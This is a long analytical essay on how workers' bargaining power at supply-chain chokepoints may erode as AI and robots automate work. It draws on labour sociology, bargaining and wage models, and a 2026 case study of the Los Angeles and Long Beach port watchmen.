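# How long human economic leverage survives as AI automates supply chains

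## What economic leverage is, and why AI could remove it

Economic leverage is the ability to win concessions by withholding something that others need. The main thing most people can withhold is their work. A railway company that cannot run trains without signallers has to reach terms with them, and a government that needs coal, cargo and an army eventually has to reach terms with miners, dockworkers and soldiers. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver describes how workers became increasingly important to war, both in industry and at the front, as rivalry between the great powers grew in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Workers used that position in militant struggles, and governments that wanted their loyalty expanded their rights as citizens and workers.

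AI puts such bargains in doubt because refusing to work is a threat only while no other person or machine can do the work at a tolerable price. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick quotes an unnamed AI chief executive who says democracy's balance of power rests on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value".

Humans would probably lose their leverage in some parts of the economy before others. Supply chains contain chokepoints, which are steps that much of the flow must pass through and that are hard to bypass. The people who keep those steps running, the bottleneck workers, can have far more leverage than their small numbers would suggest. How long humans keep a say over a largely automated economy therefore depends much more on which jobs remain than on how many.

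### Jobs, pay and property

Having a job does not by itself give a person economic leverage. Leverage depends on who would suffer if the person stopped working, how badly and how soon. An analyst may earn a large salary for reports that software could produce by the next morning, and keep the post because of a long contract or a manager's habit. This analyst would have no leverage in a strike, because the firm could replace everything it lost.

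High pay is also weak evidence of leverage, since employers sometimes raise it for their own reasons. An employer that cannot watch everyone all the time may pay an "efficiency wage", set above the market rate, because workers with more to lose slack less. Erik Olin Wright's *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000) treats such pay as a compromise that grows out of individual behaviour, with no collective power behind it. The worker gets a rent, meaning pay above what their next best job would bring. But the employer can always choose to spend the money on supervision instead, and if AI makes supervision cheaper, the rent can shrink without any dispute. Low pay may be equally weak evidence that workers lack leverage. Silver raises the possibility that workers' bargaining power and their use of it do not strictly correspond, in which case badly paid workers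 could hold a strong position for years without using it.

Property is a different source of leverage. Shareholders receive an income whether or not anyone needs their labour, and rich ones can bargain by refusing to invest. But ownership depends on the state's willingness to enforce it, whereas a strike at a power station does damage even when the courts side against the strikers. People who can still sell their labour also have a way to rebuild lost savings, while a pensioner who loses their pension may have no way to recover.

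### Structural and associational power

Wright distinguished two sources of workers' power, and Silver built on the distinction. Structural power comes from workers' position in the economic system, for instance in a tight labour market or at a strategic spot in a key industry. Associational power comes from organising, most obviously in unions and political parties. Wright also counts works councils, workers' seats on company boards and, in some circumstances, community organisations.

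Silver then splits structural power into marketplace and workplace bargaining power. People have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, when unemployment is low, or when they can leave the labour market and live on something other than wages. They have workplace bargaining power when they work in a tightly connected process, where a stoppage at one point spreads far beyond it. Silver's examples are assembly lines that stop when one segment stops, and railway strikes that halt corporations dependent on just-in-time parts.

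A single change in technology can push marketplace power and workplace power in opposite directions. The assembly line made many craft skills worthless and let employers hire people with little or no industrial experience, so marketplace power fell. It also let a small number of well-placed workers stop an entire plant, so workplace power rose. Brazil in the 1980s shows how much workers can gain through workplace power when they have little other leverage. Selwyn (2007), in *Workers' power under global capitalism*, a review of Silver's book, points out that unemployment was rising and the government was carrying out International Monetary Fund austerity programmes. Even so, real industrial wages in São Paulo, the centre of the country's car industry, rose by an average of 10 per cent a year from 1985 to 1989. The figure covers industrial wages in general, so the rise can't be credited to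 car workers alone, but Selwyn and Silver both treat their struggles as central to the wider movement.

Workers need organisation to turn a strategic position into bargaining power. A crane driver who walks off alone may lose the job by the afternoon, but if the whole port walks off and nobody crosses the picket line, the employer has to negotiate. Organisation also depends on bargaining power. Many accounts of globalisation, which Silver summarises and partly disputes, describe a vicious circle in which workers lose faith in unions that can no longer get results, and the weakened unions then struggle to defend the welfare provisions that had spared workers from competing for any job at any wage.

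Wright's main thesis is that workers' associational power hurts employers at first but begins to help them once it passes a certain threshold, because strong unions make it easier to organise training, bargain over productivity and introduce new technology without conflict. These gains all depend on the employer intending to keep its workforce.

AI would affect each kind of power differently. It reduces marketplace power directly, since a skill that software can copy is no longer scarce. Savings or a generous state benefit would let people refuse work for longer, but refusing would give them no leverage if nobody needed their work. Workplace power can last as long as one important step still needs human hands or judgement. Associational power may formally outlast both. A union whose members no longer do work that employers need can still have votes, money and public sympathy, but it can no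 longer stop production.

### How AI could end the dependence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose influence step by step as machines replace them in the roles that gave them influence. In their scenario, continued small improvements in AI are enough to cause this, without a rebellion or a coordinated power grab by the machines.

The first step in the argument is that machines become better or cheaper than people at more and more tasks, including making decisions as well as carrying them out. Firms that keep people in those tasks then fall behind competitors that use machines. This gives each employer a reason to replace people, even if most employers would prefer to live in a society where people have work.

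As firms switch from human workers to AI, less of national income goes to people for their work (the labour share). More goes to the owners of the machines and of compute, the computing capacity on which AI runs. Most people live on their wages, and spending them is also how they influence what the economy produces, because firms make what people with money will buy.

Companies and governments have looked after people partly because they needed them as workers, customers and taxpayers. Once the people in charge can get output and revenue without broad human participation, they lose much of their reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated and content. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", and the position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) likens it to the position of states that live on oil revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment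 from AI* that the system needs to keep people around to do the work for now, but later won't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and their control over economic decisions shrink. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get even basic necessities, although the economy is larger than ever. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because output and consumption could look excellent throughout.

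In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who writes on AI risk, objects to the economic step. He accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that this makes humanity as a whole powerless. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income is income from capital, and humans own the capital. If AI systems do earn wages, the ease of making more compute may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever remains. He thinks the likely outcome is an extreme concentration of power among a few owners, executives and officials. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power, even though engineers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI with human intentions, are ten times less likely than either such a concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

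Davidson is probably right that the argument, as stated, does not show why AI systems would come to own capital. But this changes little for people who work for a living, because in both accounts wages disappear and most people have nothing that the powerful need. The accounts differ on who is in charge afterwards.

Changes in the labour share don't reliably show how long leverage will last, because the share is an average. It can fall a long way while a few thousand technicians can still stop an industry. An occupation can also lose its leverage well before its pay falls, as soon as its employer has a credible substitute in reserve.

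### What AI can do in late 2026

Substitutes are arriving much faster for screen work than for manual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, handle the work of the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

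This process still needs people. In September, according to Fortune (2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and staff still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The agents are also expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the bill for top researchers at up to $23,000 a day. But the share of shorter tasks that needed no human intervention doubled in seven months, and a software engineer who is thinking of bargaining over scarce skills has to consider that rate of change.

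Robots are much further behind. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its machines in 30 homes they had never entered. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they succeeded in 56 per cent of trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, compared with 9 per cent for a model that had not learned from the company's data on human behaviour. A 2026 report by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn adds that a single safety intervention by a human counted as failure, and that Figure had already trained the robots on the same three chores in other places. The trial therefore shows that a learned skill can carry over to unfamiliar rooms, but not that the robots can learn a new trade.

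Humanoid robots are now working in factories, but humans are still faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). The logistics company GXO aims to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that worldwide shipments reached 16,500 in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier, but it describes most humanoids as research machines, showpieces or early factory and warehouse workers. Employers can also replace manual workers with purpose-built machines, as mines and ports did long before robots could handle tasks like folding a towel.

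### What past bottleneck workers can show

No economy has yet automated its last human chokepoint, so the evidence has to come from groups that hold or have held such positions. The most useful are dockworkers, miners and chip workers, whose histories can show how long employers take to find a way round a group, what they try first, and which defences work for a while. Silver argues more generally that forecasts about labour should rest on comparisons with similar periods, because only comparison can separate what recurs from what is new.

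Such comparisons are also a reason to be cautious about concluding that workers have lost their leverage. Early in the twentieth century, observers were certain that mass production would kill labour movements, because it made most union members' skills obsolete and drew in a workforce that ethnic divisions seemed bound to keep apart. People came to see mass production as a source of workers' strength only after unions had organised the big plants. Carmakers later expanded from North America into Western Europe in the 1950s and 1960s, and then into Brazil, South Africa and South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s, but Silver found that in each place the investment created a new workforce that also became militant.

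The analogy is limited mainly because every new process in the past still needed people, so employers who escaped one group of workers came to depend on another. A miner whose pit closed could look for work in a factory, on a building site or in an office. The move was often painful and the new job might be worse, but the economy still needed human work, and leverage passed to other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts this with AI, whose breadth suggests that displacement could be permanent. AI may still resemble the earlier upheavals if people keep finding new tasks they do better than machines, but if AI systems learn each new task about as quickly as it appears, displaced workers will have no new industry to move to.

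The old cases are therefore better evidence about how workers lose one chokepoint than about what happens when they lose many at once. Past strikers could also often count on workers in neighbouring trades to refuse to handle the cargo or cross the picket line. As machines take over those trades' work, the remaining bottleneck workers lose that help, even if their own step is not automated.

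## How a small group of workers can halt a large system

The leverage workers gain by threatening to stop work depends on how much the stoppage would cost the employer after it has done what it can to limit the loss. That cost depends on how much the employer loses per day, how long its stocks last, how quickly and cheaply it can bring in a substitute, how long the workers can manage without pay, and whether other workers join them.

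### What makes a stoppage expensive

The daily loss from a port strike depends on the time of year. Schuler reports in *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals* (2026) that the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach together handled a record 2.04 million twenty-foot container units in September 2026. US retailers expected imports through the country's major ports to fall from 2.25 million units in October to 2 million in November as the holiday rush wound down, so a port strike in October would have done more damage than the same strike a month later. The loss also continues after the workers return, because cargo has piled up. Trade associations quoted in Schuler's *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike* (2026) warned that clearing such a backlog could take weeks or months.

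Stockpiles delay the losses from a strike. A power station with a large heap of coal can run for months after the miners walk out, but a port cannot stockpile the unloading of ships. Its customers can protect themselves a little by bringing goods in before a strike.

Shippers can also switch ports. During slow contract talks on the West Coast in 2022, they moved cargo to East and Gulf Coast ports, and Air Freight News suggests that the West Coast may have lost as much as 15 per cent of its market. This hurts dockworkers as well as terminals, since the cargo may not come back. A union that threatens to strike too often can reduce the traffic that gives it leverage.

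How long workers can strike depends on their savings, strike funds and chances of finding temporary work. A small group in a big union can hold out longer because thousands of working colleagues can each give a little to support a few hundred strikers. But if those colleagues refuse to cross the picket line, they lose their wages too. Their refusal raises the employer's daily losses but also uses up the workers' money faster. It therefore works much better in a short strike, timed for when a stoppage is expensive for the employer, than in a long one.

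### Splitting the gain from a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two parties would divide the gain from an agreement if the division met a few reasonable conditions, for instance that they leave no money on the table. The calculation starts from each side's outside option, meaning what it gets if they reach no agreement. Let S be the total sum available if they agree, W the workers' outside option, E the employer's outside option, and x the amount the workers receive. The Nash solution is the x that makes this product as large as possible:

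(x − W)^β × (S − x − E)^(1 − β)

The symbol β is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the workers' bargaining strength. Nash's original version treats the parties as equals, so β is one half. Later theorists linked β to patience, with the side that finds waiting easier getting the larger share. Solving for x gives

x = W + β(S − W − E)

Each side first gets the equivalent of its outside option, and the two then share the rest. Anything that improves the employer's position during a strike raises E and so lowers x, even if no strike happens.

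Suppose a factory depends on 1,000 technicians and earns $1 million a day after paying for everything except their work. A strike would last 30 days, so S is $30 million. Each striking technician would get $3,000 over the month from the strike fund and odd jobs, so W is $3 million. The factory keeps earning while it can sell from its stockpile, which, for simplicity, it can refill afterwards at no extra cost. In the table below, β is one half and only the size of the stockpile changes.

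| Days of stock | Employer's outside option (E) | Gain from agreeing (S − W − E) | Settlement per technician for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $27 million | $16,500 |
| 10 | $10 million | $17 million | $11,500 |
| 20 | $20 million | $7 million | $6,500 |
| 27 | $27 million | $0 | $3,000 |

Each extra day of stock takes $500 off every technician's monthly pay, although they do the same work. With 27 days of stock, they get no more than they would on strike. A 20-day stock saves the employer $10 million on a single month's settlement, so the employer has a strong reason to build one after the first expensive dispute.

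A substitute works in the same way. Suppose the factory has no stock but can bring in replacements from the eleventh day, at a cost of $200,000 a day. It then earns $800,000 on each of the last 20 days, E rises to $16 million, and the technicians settle for $8,500. If the factory also has ten days of stock, the stock lasts until the replacements start, and the settlement drops to $3,500. An AI system that could take over at ten days' notice would lower the settlement in the same way, even if it were never switched on. Strikers can do serious damage only between the day the stock runs out and the day a substitute starts work.

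The formula does not account for employers and unions misjudging each other. If both sides knew every number in the table, they would settle without a strike. But employers underestimate how long workers will hold out, and unions overestimate how much a strike hurts the employer. Warehouse workers at C&H Sugar in Crockett, California, walked out on 15 June 2026, and the company's dockworkers refused to cross their picket line. More than four weeks later, the company had not met their demands, according to the Harry Bridges Center for Labor Studies' *Standing in solidarity with striking workers and workers across supply chains* (2026). Even when colleagues join a strike, an employer that is able to wait may do so.

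### When it helps to be a small part of costs

A settlement lasts only if the employer still wants the workers at the new wage. Over several years, a firm can hire fewer workers in response to higher pay, and its customers can buy less if prices rise. In *Principles of Economics*, the economist Alfred Marshall called the demand for things like flour mills and ovens "derived", because people want them only for the bread they help to make. The demand for most work is derived in the same sense.

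Marshall asked when one trade, such as plasterers, could push up its pay a long way without losing much work, and gave four conditions:

- Builders have no good way of avoiding plaster, or of getting the plastering done tolerably well by outsiders at a moderate price.
- People who want houses will pay more for them rather than go without.
- Plasterers' wages are only a small part of the cost of a house.
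- Bricklayers and the other trades will accept lower pay rather than stand idle, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

John Hicks showed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that being a small part of costs helps a group of workers only if buyers can switch products more easily than employers can replace the workers. Bottleneck workers therefore don't always benefit from their small share of costs, even though they are usually few and their wages barely affect the final price.

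In the simplest case, where the employer can buy as much of everything else as it likes at a fixed price, the rule is

λ = (1 − k)σ + kη

Here λ is the percentage of jobs the group loses when its pay rises by 1 per cent, and k is the group's share of total costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the employer can replace the group with other workers or machines, and η measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the product's price rises. So λ is a weighted average of σ and η. For a group with a very small share of costs, λ depends almost entirely on how easily the employer can replace the group.

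If η, customers' sensitivity to price, is 1 and σ, the ease of replacing the workers, is only 0.2, a group that makes up 5 per cent of costs loses about 2.4 per cent of its jobs when it wins a 10 per cent pay rise. A group that makes up half of costs loses about 6 per cent. If a new machine raises σ to 3, the small group loses about 29 per cent of its jobs and the large one about 20 per cent. The small group was safer before the machine because its wages barely affected prices, but that no longer protects it once the employer can replace it easily.

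Automation can therefore turn a group's small size from a protection into a weakness, even if its share of costs stays the same, by raising σ above η. The value of σ also depends on how long the employer has to adjust. In the first week of a strike it may be close to zero, because the employer has only the equipment and trained people already on site. Over ten years it may be large, so workers who are nearly irreplaceable during a strike can still be replaced through long-term investment.

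### Why a tiny input can bring down a large output

Economists once had good reason to expect small industries to matter little to the whole economy. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a small change in an industry's productivity changes national output in proportion to the industry's sales divided by gross domestic product (GDP). If an industry has sales worth 3 per cent of GDP and becomes 10 per cent less productive, output falls by about 0.3 per cent. The theorem assumes efficient markets, where the price of a good reflects what one more unit is worth to its buyers. Under that assumption, sales figures are enough to predict the effect of a small shock, without tracing who supplies whom.

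An industry's sales are a poor guide to the damage a large shock to it would do. Baqaee and Farhi, in *EconomicDynamics Research Agenda*, compare Walmart with the US electricity industry, each with sales of roughly 3 per cent of GDP. If Walmart closed, most of its customers could soon shop elsewhere. If the power went off, the other shops would close too. Prices don't capture this difference because they reflect the value of the last unit sold, which may be the electricity that heats a swimming pool, and give little indication of the value of the units that keep hospitals open.

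*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's calculation to larger shocks. When an input that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises so much that buyers spend a larger share of their money on it. The average of the industry's share before and after the shock therefore gives a better estimate of the damage than the share before it. A chart in NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* shows oil spending rising from around 2 per cent of world output in 1970 to a peak of about 7.5 per cent around 1979–80, which makes the average more than twice the starting share. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that such effects almost triple the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

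A strike can be a very large shock because it may remove most of an input overnight. Suppose an input accounts for 1 per cent of an economy's costs and is hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. If its supply falls by half and everything else stays fixed, a standard production function gives a 3.4 per cent fall in output, compared with the 0.5 per cent found by multiplying the input's cost share by the loss. If the supply falls by 90 per cent, output falls by 68 per cent. Doubling the supply adds only about 0.2 per cent. The input's share of costs in normal times is therefore a poor guide to the power of the people who provide it, because it doesn't reflect how much output would fall in a severe shortage.

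These large losses don't automatically give workers leverage, because much of the damage falls on people outside the negotiation. A terminal operator loses its own fees and perhaps some customers, but it doesn't bear the losses of an inland car plant that runs out of parts. The employer will take such losses into account only if customers, courts or politicians force it to.

### The Los Angeles and Long Beach watchmen

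In the autumn of 2026, about 250 security guards at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach nearly put these ideas to the test. The guards, known on the docks as watchmen, belong to Local 26 of the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU). They are unarmed, and they check the identity of drivers and staff at the terminal gates, patrol the yards and guard valuable cargo. They make up only about 2 per cent of the ILWU's workforce at the two ports but work at six of the 12 terminals, according to Donegan's *Strike vote by security workers threatens to halt most cargo* (2026). Those six terminals handle more than half of the ports' cargo, including about 85 per cent at Long Beach and 33 per cent at Los Angeles. Together, the two ports move over 31 per cent of the country's containerised goods.

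The watchmen's contract ran out in July 2025, and they kept working under a series of extensions while their union negotiated with the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for the terminal operators. On 23 October 2026 Luisa Gratz, the president of Local 26, wrote to other maritime unions to warn of a possible strike and ask them to respect it. The two sides moved the deadline from 1 to 4 November, and then to 20 November. By then the ports were full of holiday goods, car parts and, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026), equipment for building AI data centres.

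Stopping the gates would have been a nuisance, but the larger threat was that thousands of longshore workers, clerks and foremen would honour the picket line, which would have stopped the cranes. The employers expected them to do so even though they had their own contracts until 2028 and no dispute with the terminals. Employers had some reason to stress the danger, since it brought public pressure to settle, but the ports' history supports their prediction. In 2012, about 70 picketing clerical workers from another ILWU local stopped nearly all cargo at the same ports, according to gCaptain's *Port strike cripples ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach*. The clerical workers later approved a new contract with their 14 employers, as LAist reports in *Clerical workers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach*.

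Support is not always so complete. HeraldNet's *Labor dispute shuts L.A., Long Beach ports* describes a later dispute in which truck drivers picketed six terminals and dockworkers walked out at only four. The watchmen could probably have counted on more support, because they belonged to the dockworkers' own union and the truck drivers did not. Still, the letter from Gratz was only a request, and the union for ships' deck officers answered it by promising its members further guidance nearer the deadline.

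The employers' offer was small relative to the trade it protected. *Strike Threat Looms at Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach* (Schuler, 2026) reports that they offered each watchman a one-off bonus of $3,200 and a raise that would lift average full-time earnings from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000. If all 250 watchmen worked full time, the raise would cost at most $7 million a year. The six terminals handled about 6.2 million containers in 2025, so the raise would add little more than a dollar per container. Hardly any importer would change ports over that, so in this respect the watchmen fit Marshall's condition about small costs well.

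Hicks's correction fits the watchmen less well. Cameras, automated gates and outside security firms could probably do much of their work, and the harbour patrol and city police already guard the wider port. If only the 250 watchmen had stopped work, the terminals might have found cover within days, but they could not have replaced thousands of crane drivers and clerks so quickly. Most of the watchmen's leverage therefore came from colleagues whose work was harder to do without, and it would have vanished if those colleagues had gone to work.

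The employers also publicised an estimate that cargo through the six terminals was linked to $885 billion of economic activity in 2025, or about $2.4 billion a day. As Schuler points out, that figure does not measure what a strike would cost. Much of the trade would have arrived late or by another route, and most of the losses would have fallen on importers, exporters and hauliers. On 20 November more than 110 trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Retail Federation, urged both sides to keep talking. Pressure from across the economy had already helped to push the strike deadline back several times, according to The Maritime Executive's *LA/Long Beach Terminals Reach Deal With Union Watchmen to Avoid Strike* (2026). Damage to outsiders can therefore hurt strikers as well as help them, because outsiders want the cargo to move and may not care which side gives way.

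The two sides reached a tentative agreement on Saturday 21 November, with the help of federal mediators. Local 26's members still had to ratify it, and the old contract would stay in force until they did, according to Reuters' *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026). The result of that vote does not appear to have been public by early December. The terms were not available when the parties announced the deal, according to MyNewsLA's *Security Workers Reach Deal, Averting Strike at LA, Long Beach Ports* (2026), so the last known figures come from the employers' offer. That offer also kept fully paid health care, which the employers valued at more than $62,000 a year, and raised the top pension to $93,200.

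These are very high earnings for unarmed guards, and most of the difference from ordinary guards' pay is probably a rent from the union's position at the ports. It is harder to tell how much the strike threat added. The employers had offered the $198,000 by 18 November, three days before the deadline, so if the final terms turn out to be close to that, the watchmen gained little by holding out after the offer. An earlier threat may have prompted the offer, but by then the talks had gone on for more than a year.

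Pay may also be the less important part of the deal. Nanette Barragán, a member of Congress who backed the watchmen, had called for "protections against automation" as well as better wages, in a statement quoted by MyNewsLA's *Port Watchmen Contract Deadline Nears as Strike Threat Looms* (2026). If the agreement lets the terminals install gates that check credentials without a guard, the watchmen could earn $198,000 for a few years and then lose their jobs, along with their ability to picket. A clause restricting such gates, like those in some dockworkers' contracts, would preserve their bargaining power.

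## Why automation first raises and then caps the pay of the remaining workers

Automatic gates threaten the watchmen's jobs, but automation elsewhere in the port might make their work more valuable, since a terminal with faster cranes loses more when a gate closes. Work that only people can do generally becomes more valuable as the machines around it improve. Once a machine can do that work too, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more than the machine would cost.

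### When tasks multiply

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because cold weather made one kind of them, seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a production function, a formula that links inputs to output, for processes in which one mistake can ruin the whole product:

y = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

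Here n is the number of tasks, k is the amount of capital, a is the strength of capital's effect on output, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone performs perfectly. Each q is the quality of one task, meaning the average share of the product's full value that remains after it. A q of 0.95 can mean that the worker ruins one product in 20, or that every product loses 5 per cent of its value.

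Because the qualities multiply, good work at one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. Suppose a product takes ten tasks, and a better worker raises the quality of the tenth from 0.5 to 0.95. If the other nine each have a quality of 0.8, this adds 6 per cent of the product's full value. If they each have a quality of 0.95, it adds 28 per cent. Kremer used this to explain why secretaries at major law firms earn more than those at local offices. Reliable machines raise the value of a good worker in the same way as reliable colleagues do.

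*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker's time is limited. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the time saved on the remaining tasks and do them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call "focus".

For example, suppose a worker has ten hours to divide among five tasks, which make a product worth $1,000 if all of them go perfectly. Spending h hours on a task gives it a quality of h/(h + 1), so each extra hour helps, but less than the one before. Working alone, the worker does best by spending two hours on each task, and the product is worth $132. If machines with a quality of 0.9 take over four of the tasks, the worker can spend all ten hours on the fifth, and the value rises to $596. It would have been $437 if the worker had still spent only two hours on the fifth task, so the extra time adds $159.

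Focus also makes the last task harder to automate. If machines cost nothing, a machine with a quality of 0.51 can take over the first of the five tasks. The worker does that task better, at 0.67, but can use the time saved to improve the other four. To take over the last task, a machine needs a quality of 0.91, because by then the worker spends the whole day on that task.

In the same example, the worker's advantage ends once a machine with a quality of 0.9 can do the fifth task too. The firm can then make a product worth $590 without any workers. The worker is still slightly better than the machine, but the firm would be worse off paying them more than $6 above the machine's cost.

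Even before that point, the worker may not receive the gain. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. That requires customers to want much more of the product. In the example, each worker's output is worth about 4.5 times as much as before, so a firm needs far fewer workers if its sales stay the same. The remaining task may also be one that many people can do. Pay can rise if software takes over the bookkeeping and leaves difficult exceptions that fewer people are qualified to handle, but it can fall if software takes over the difficult diagnosis and leaves form-filling that more people can do.

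Firms may also skip the stage at which one human task remains. Introducing AI is expensive, and the economist Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a firm is more willing to pay for it when the whole job can be automated, which is easier if the job has few tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines jobs made up of consecutive steps. If AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the final result. A human step in the middle adds another check, so a firm may give that step to AI even where a person would do it better. The paper also finds, in data on how people already use AI, that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. A human task surrounded by automated ones is therefore less secure than the O-ring formula suggests.

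### A wage that rises and then falls

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model a whole economy in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. A machine and a worker are equally productive at any task both can do.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the economy has nine machines for each worker. If machines can do a share m of the tasks, output per worker in their model is

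Y = 1 / (m²/9 + (1 − m)²)

for any m up to 0.9. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 68% | 6.5 | 4.3 | 67% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

At first, machines make the output of automated tasks plentiful, so the tasks that still need people become relatively scarce and the wage more than quadruples. Once about 68 per cent of tasks are automated, the wage starts to fall, mainly because workers are crowding into fewer and fewer tasks. At 90 per cent, human tasks are no scarcer than automated ones, and an extra worker is worth the same as an extra machine. The wage is then back where it started, even though a tenth of all tasks still need people.

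The labour share falls until machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, even while wages are rising. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share at which wages peak depends only on the amount of capital per worker. With nine machines per worker, that share is about two-thirds. They conclude that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, but this would hold only while the labour share is still above the level at which wages peak.

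When there are more machines per worker, wages peak at a higher level of automation. With 99 machines per worker instead of nine, the wage at 90 per cent automation is about 30 instead of 1, because the output of automated tasks is so plentiful that human work is scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

These results hold only if the elasticity is below one, and there is some evidence that it is. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. They call complementary tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task caps output even when every other task is available in unlimited amounts.

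But weak links also make it very profitable to automate the work that is holding output back. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving their machines and workers at the historical rate. The figure is rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they call "heroic".

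### The cost of the compute that could replace a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages would settle after the rise ends. He assumes that AI developers eventually achieve AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that the stock of compute keeps growing without limit. In his model, computers do physical work by controlling machines.

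Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must increase for the economy to keep growing; if it doesn't, the value of an extra hour of it rises without limit. His possible examples include energy production, logistics, science and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming enormously expensive. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and customer support. This division concerns long-run growth, so it doesn't match the one between chokepoints and other steps in a supply chain. Work can be supplementary even if its absence would stop deliveries this week.

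In his model, compute eventually does all bottleneck work, possibly with people working alongside it. If only people could do some bottleneck job, their number would stay roughly fixed while compute made everything else more plentiful. The value of an extra hour of their work would rise, and their pay with it, until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. Firms would then switch to compute.

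Once this has happened, a worker in a job that compute also does earns

W = A × C

where C is the amount of compute needed to match the worker and A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. If a worker can do several kinds of work, C refers to the one that takes the most compute, because that is where a person saves the most. People in supplementary jobs that firms haven't automated earn less than A × C. If they cost more than that, firms would automate their jobs too.

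The total output of an economy in which all work is bottleneck work becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute and H is the compute needed to match all human workers together. In Kremer's formula, one missing task reduces output to zero. Here people and compute simply add up, so if everyone stopped working, the economy would lose only the part that comes from H.

Suppose an AI system needs 100 chips to do a technician's job. As automation spreads through the rest of the factory, the technician's work becomes more valuable, but chips also become cheaper to rent. The technician earns either the value of the work or the cost of renting 100 chips, whichever is lower.

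| Rent per chip, per hour | Cost of replacing the technician, per hour | Value of the technician's work if nothing could replace it, per hour | Technician's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $300 | $50 | $50 |
| $1.50 | $150 | $80 | $80 |
| $0.75 | $75 | $120 | $75 |
| $0.30 | $30 | $180 | $30 |

At first the cap is too high to matter, and the technician's pay rises with the value of the work. In the last row, the work is worth the most, but the technician earns less than at the start. Better algorithms lower the cap in the same way. If the system needed 50 chips instead of 100, every figure in the second column would halve.

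Better algorithms have so far cut the cost of a given level of language model performance more than better chips have. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, cites estimates that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, compared with 45-fold for more efficient hardware.

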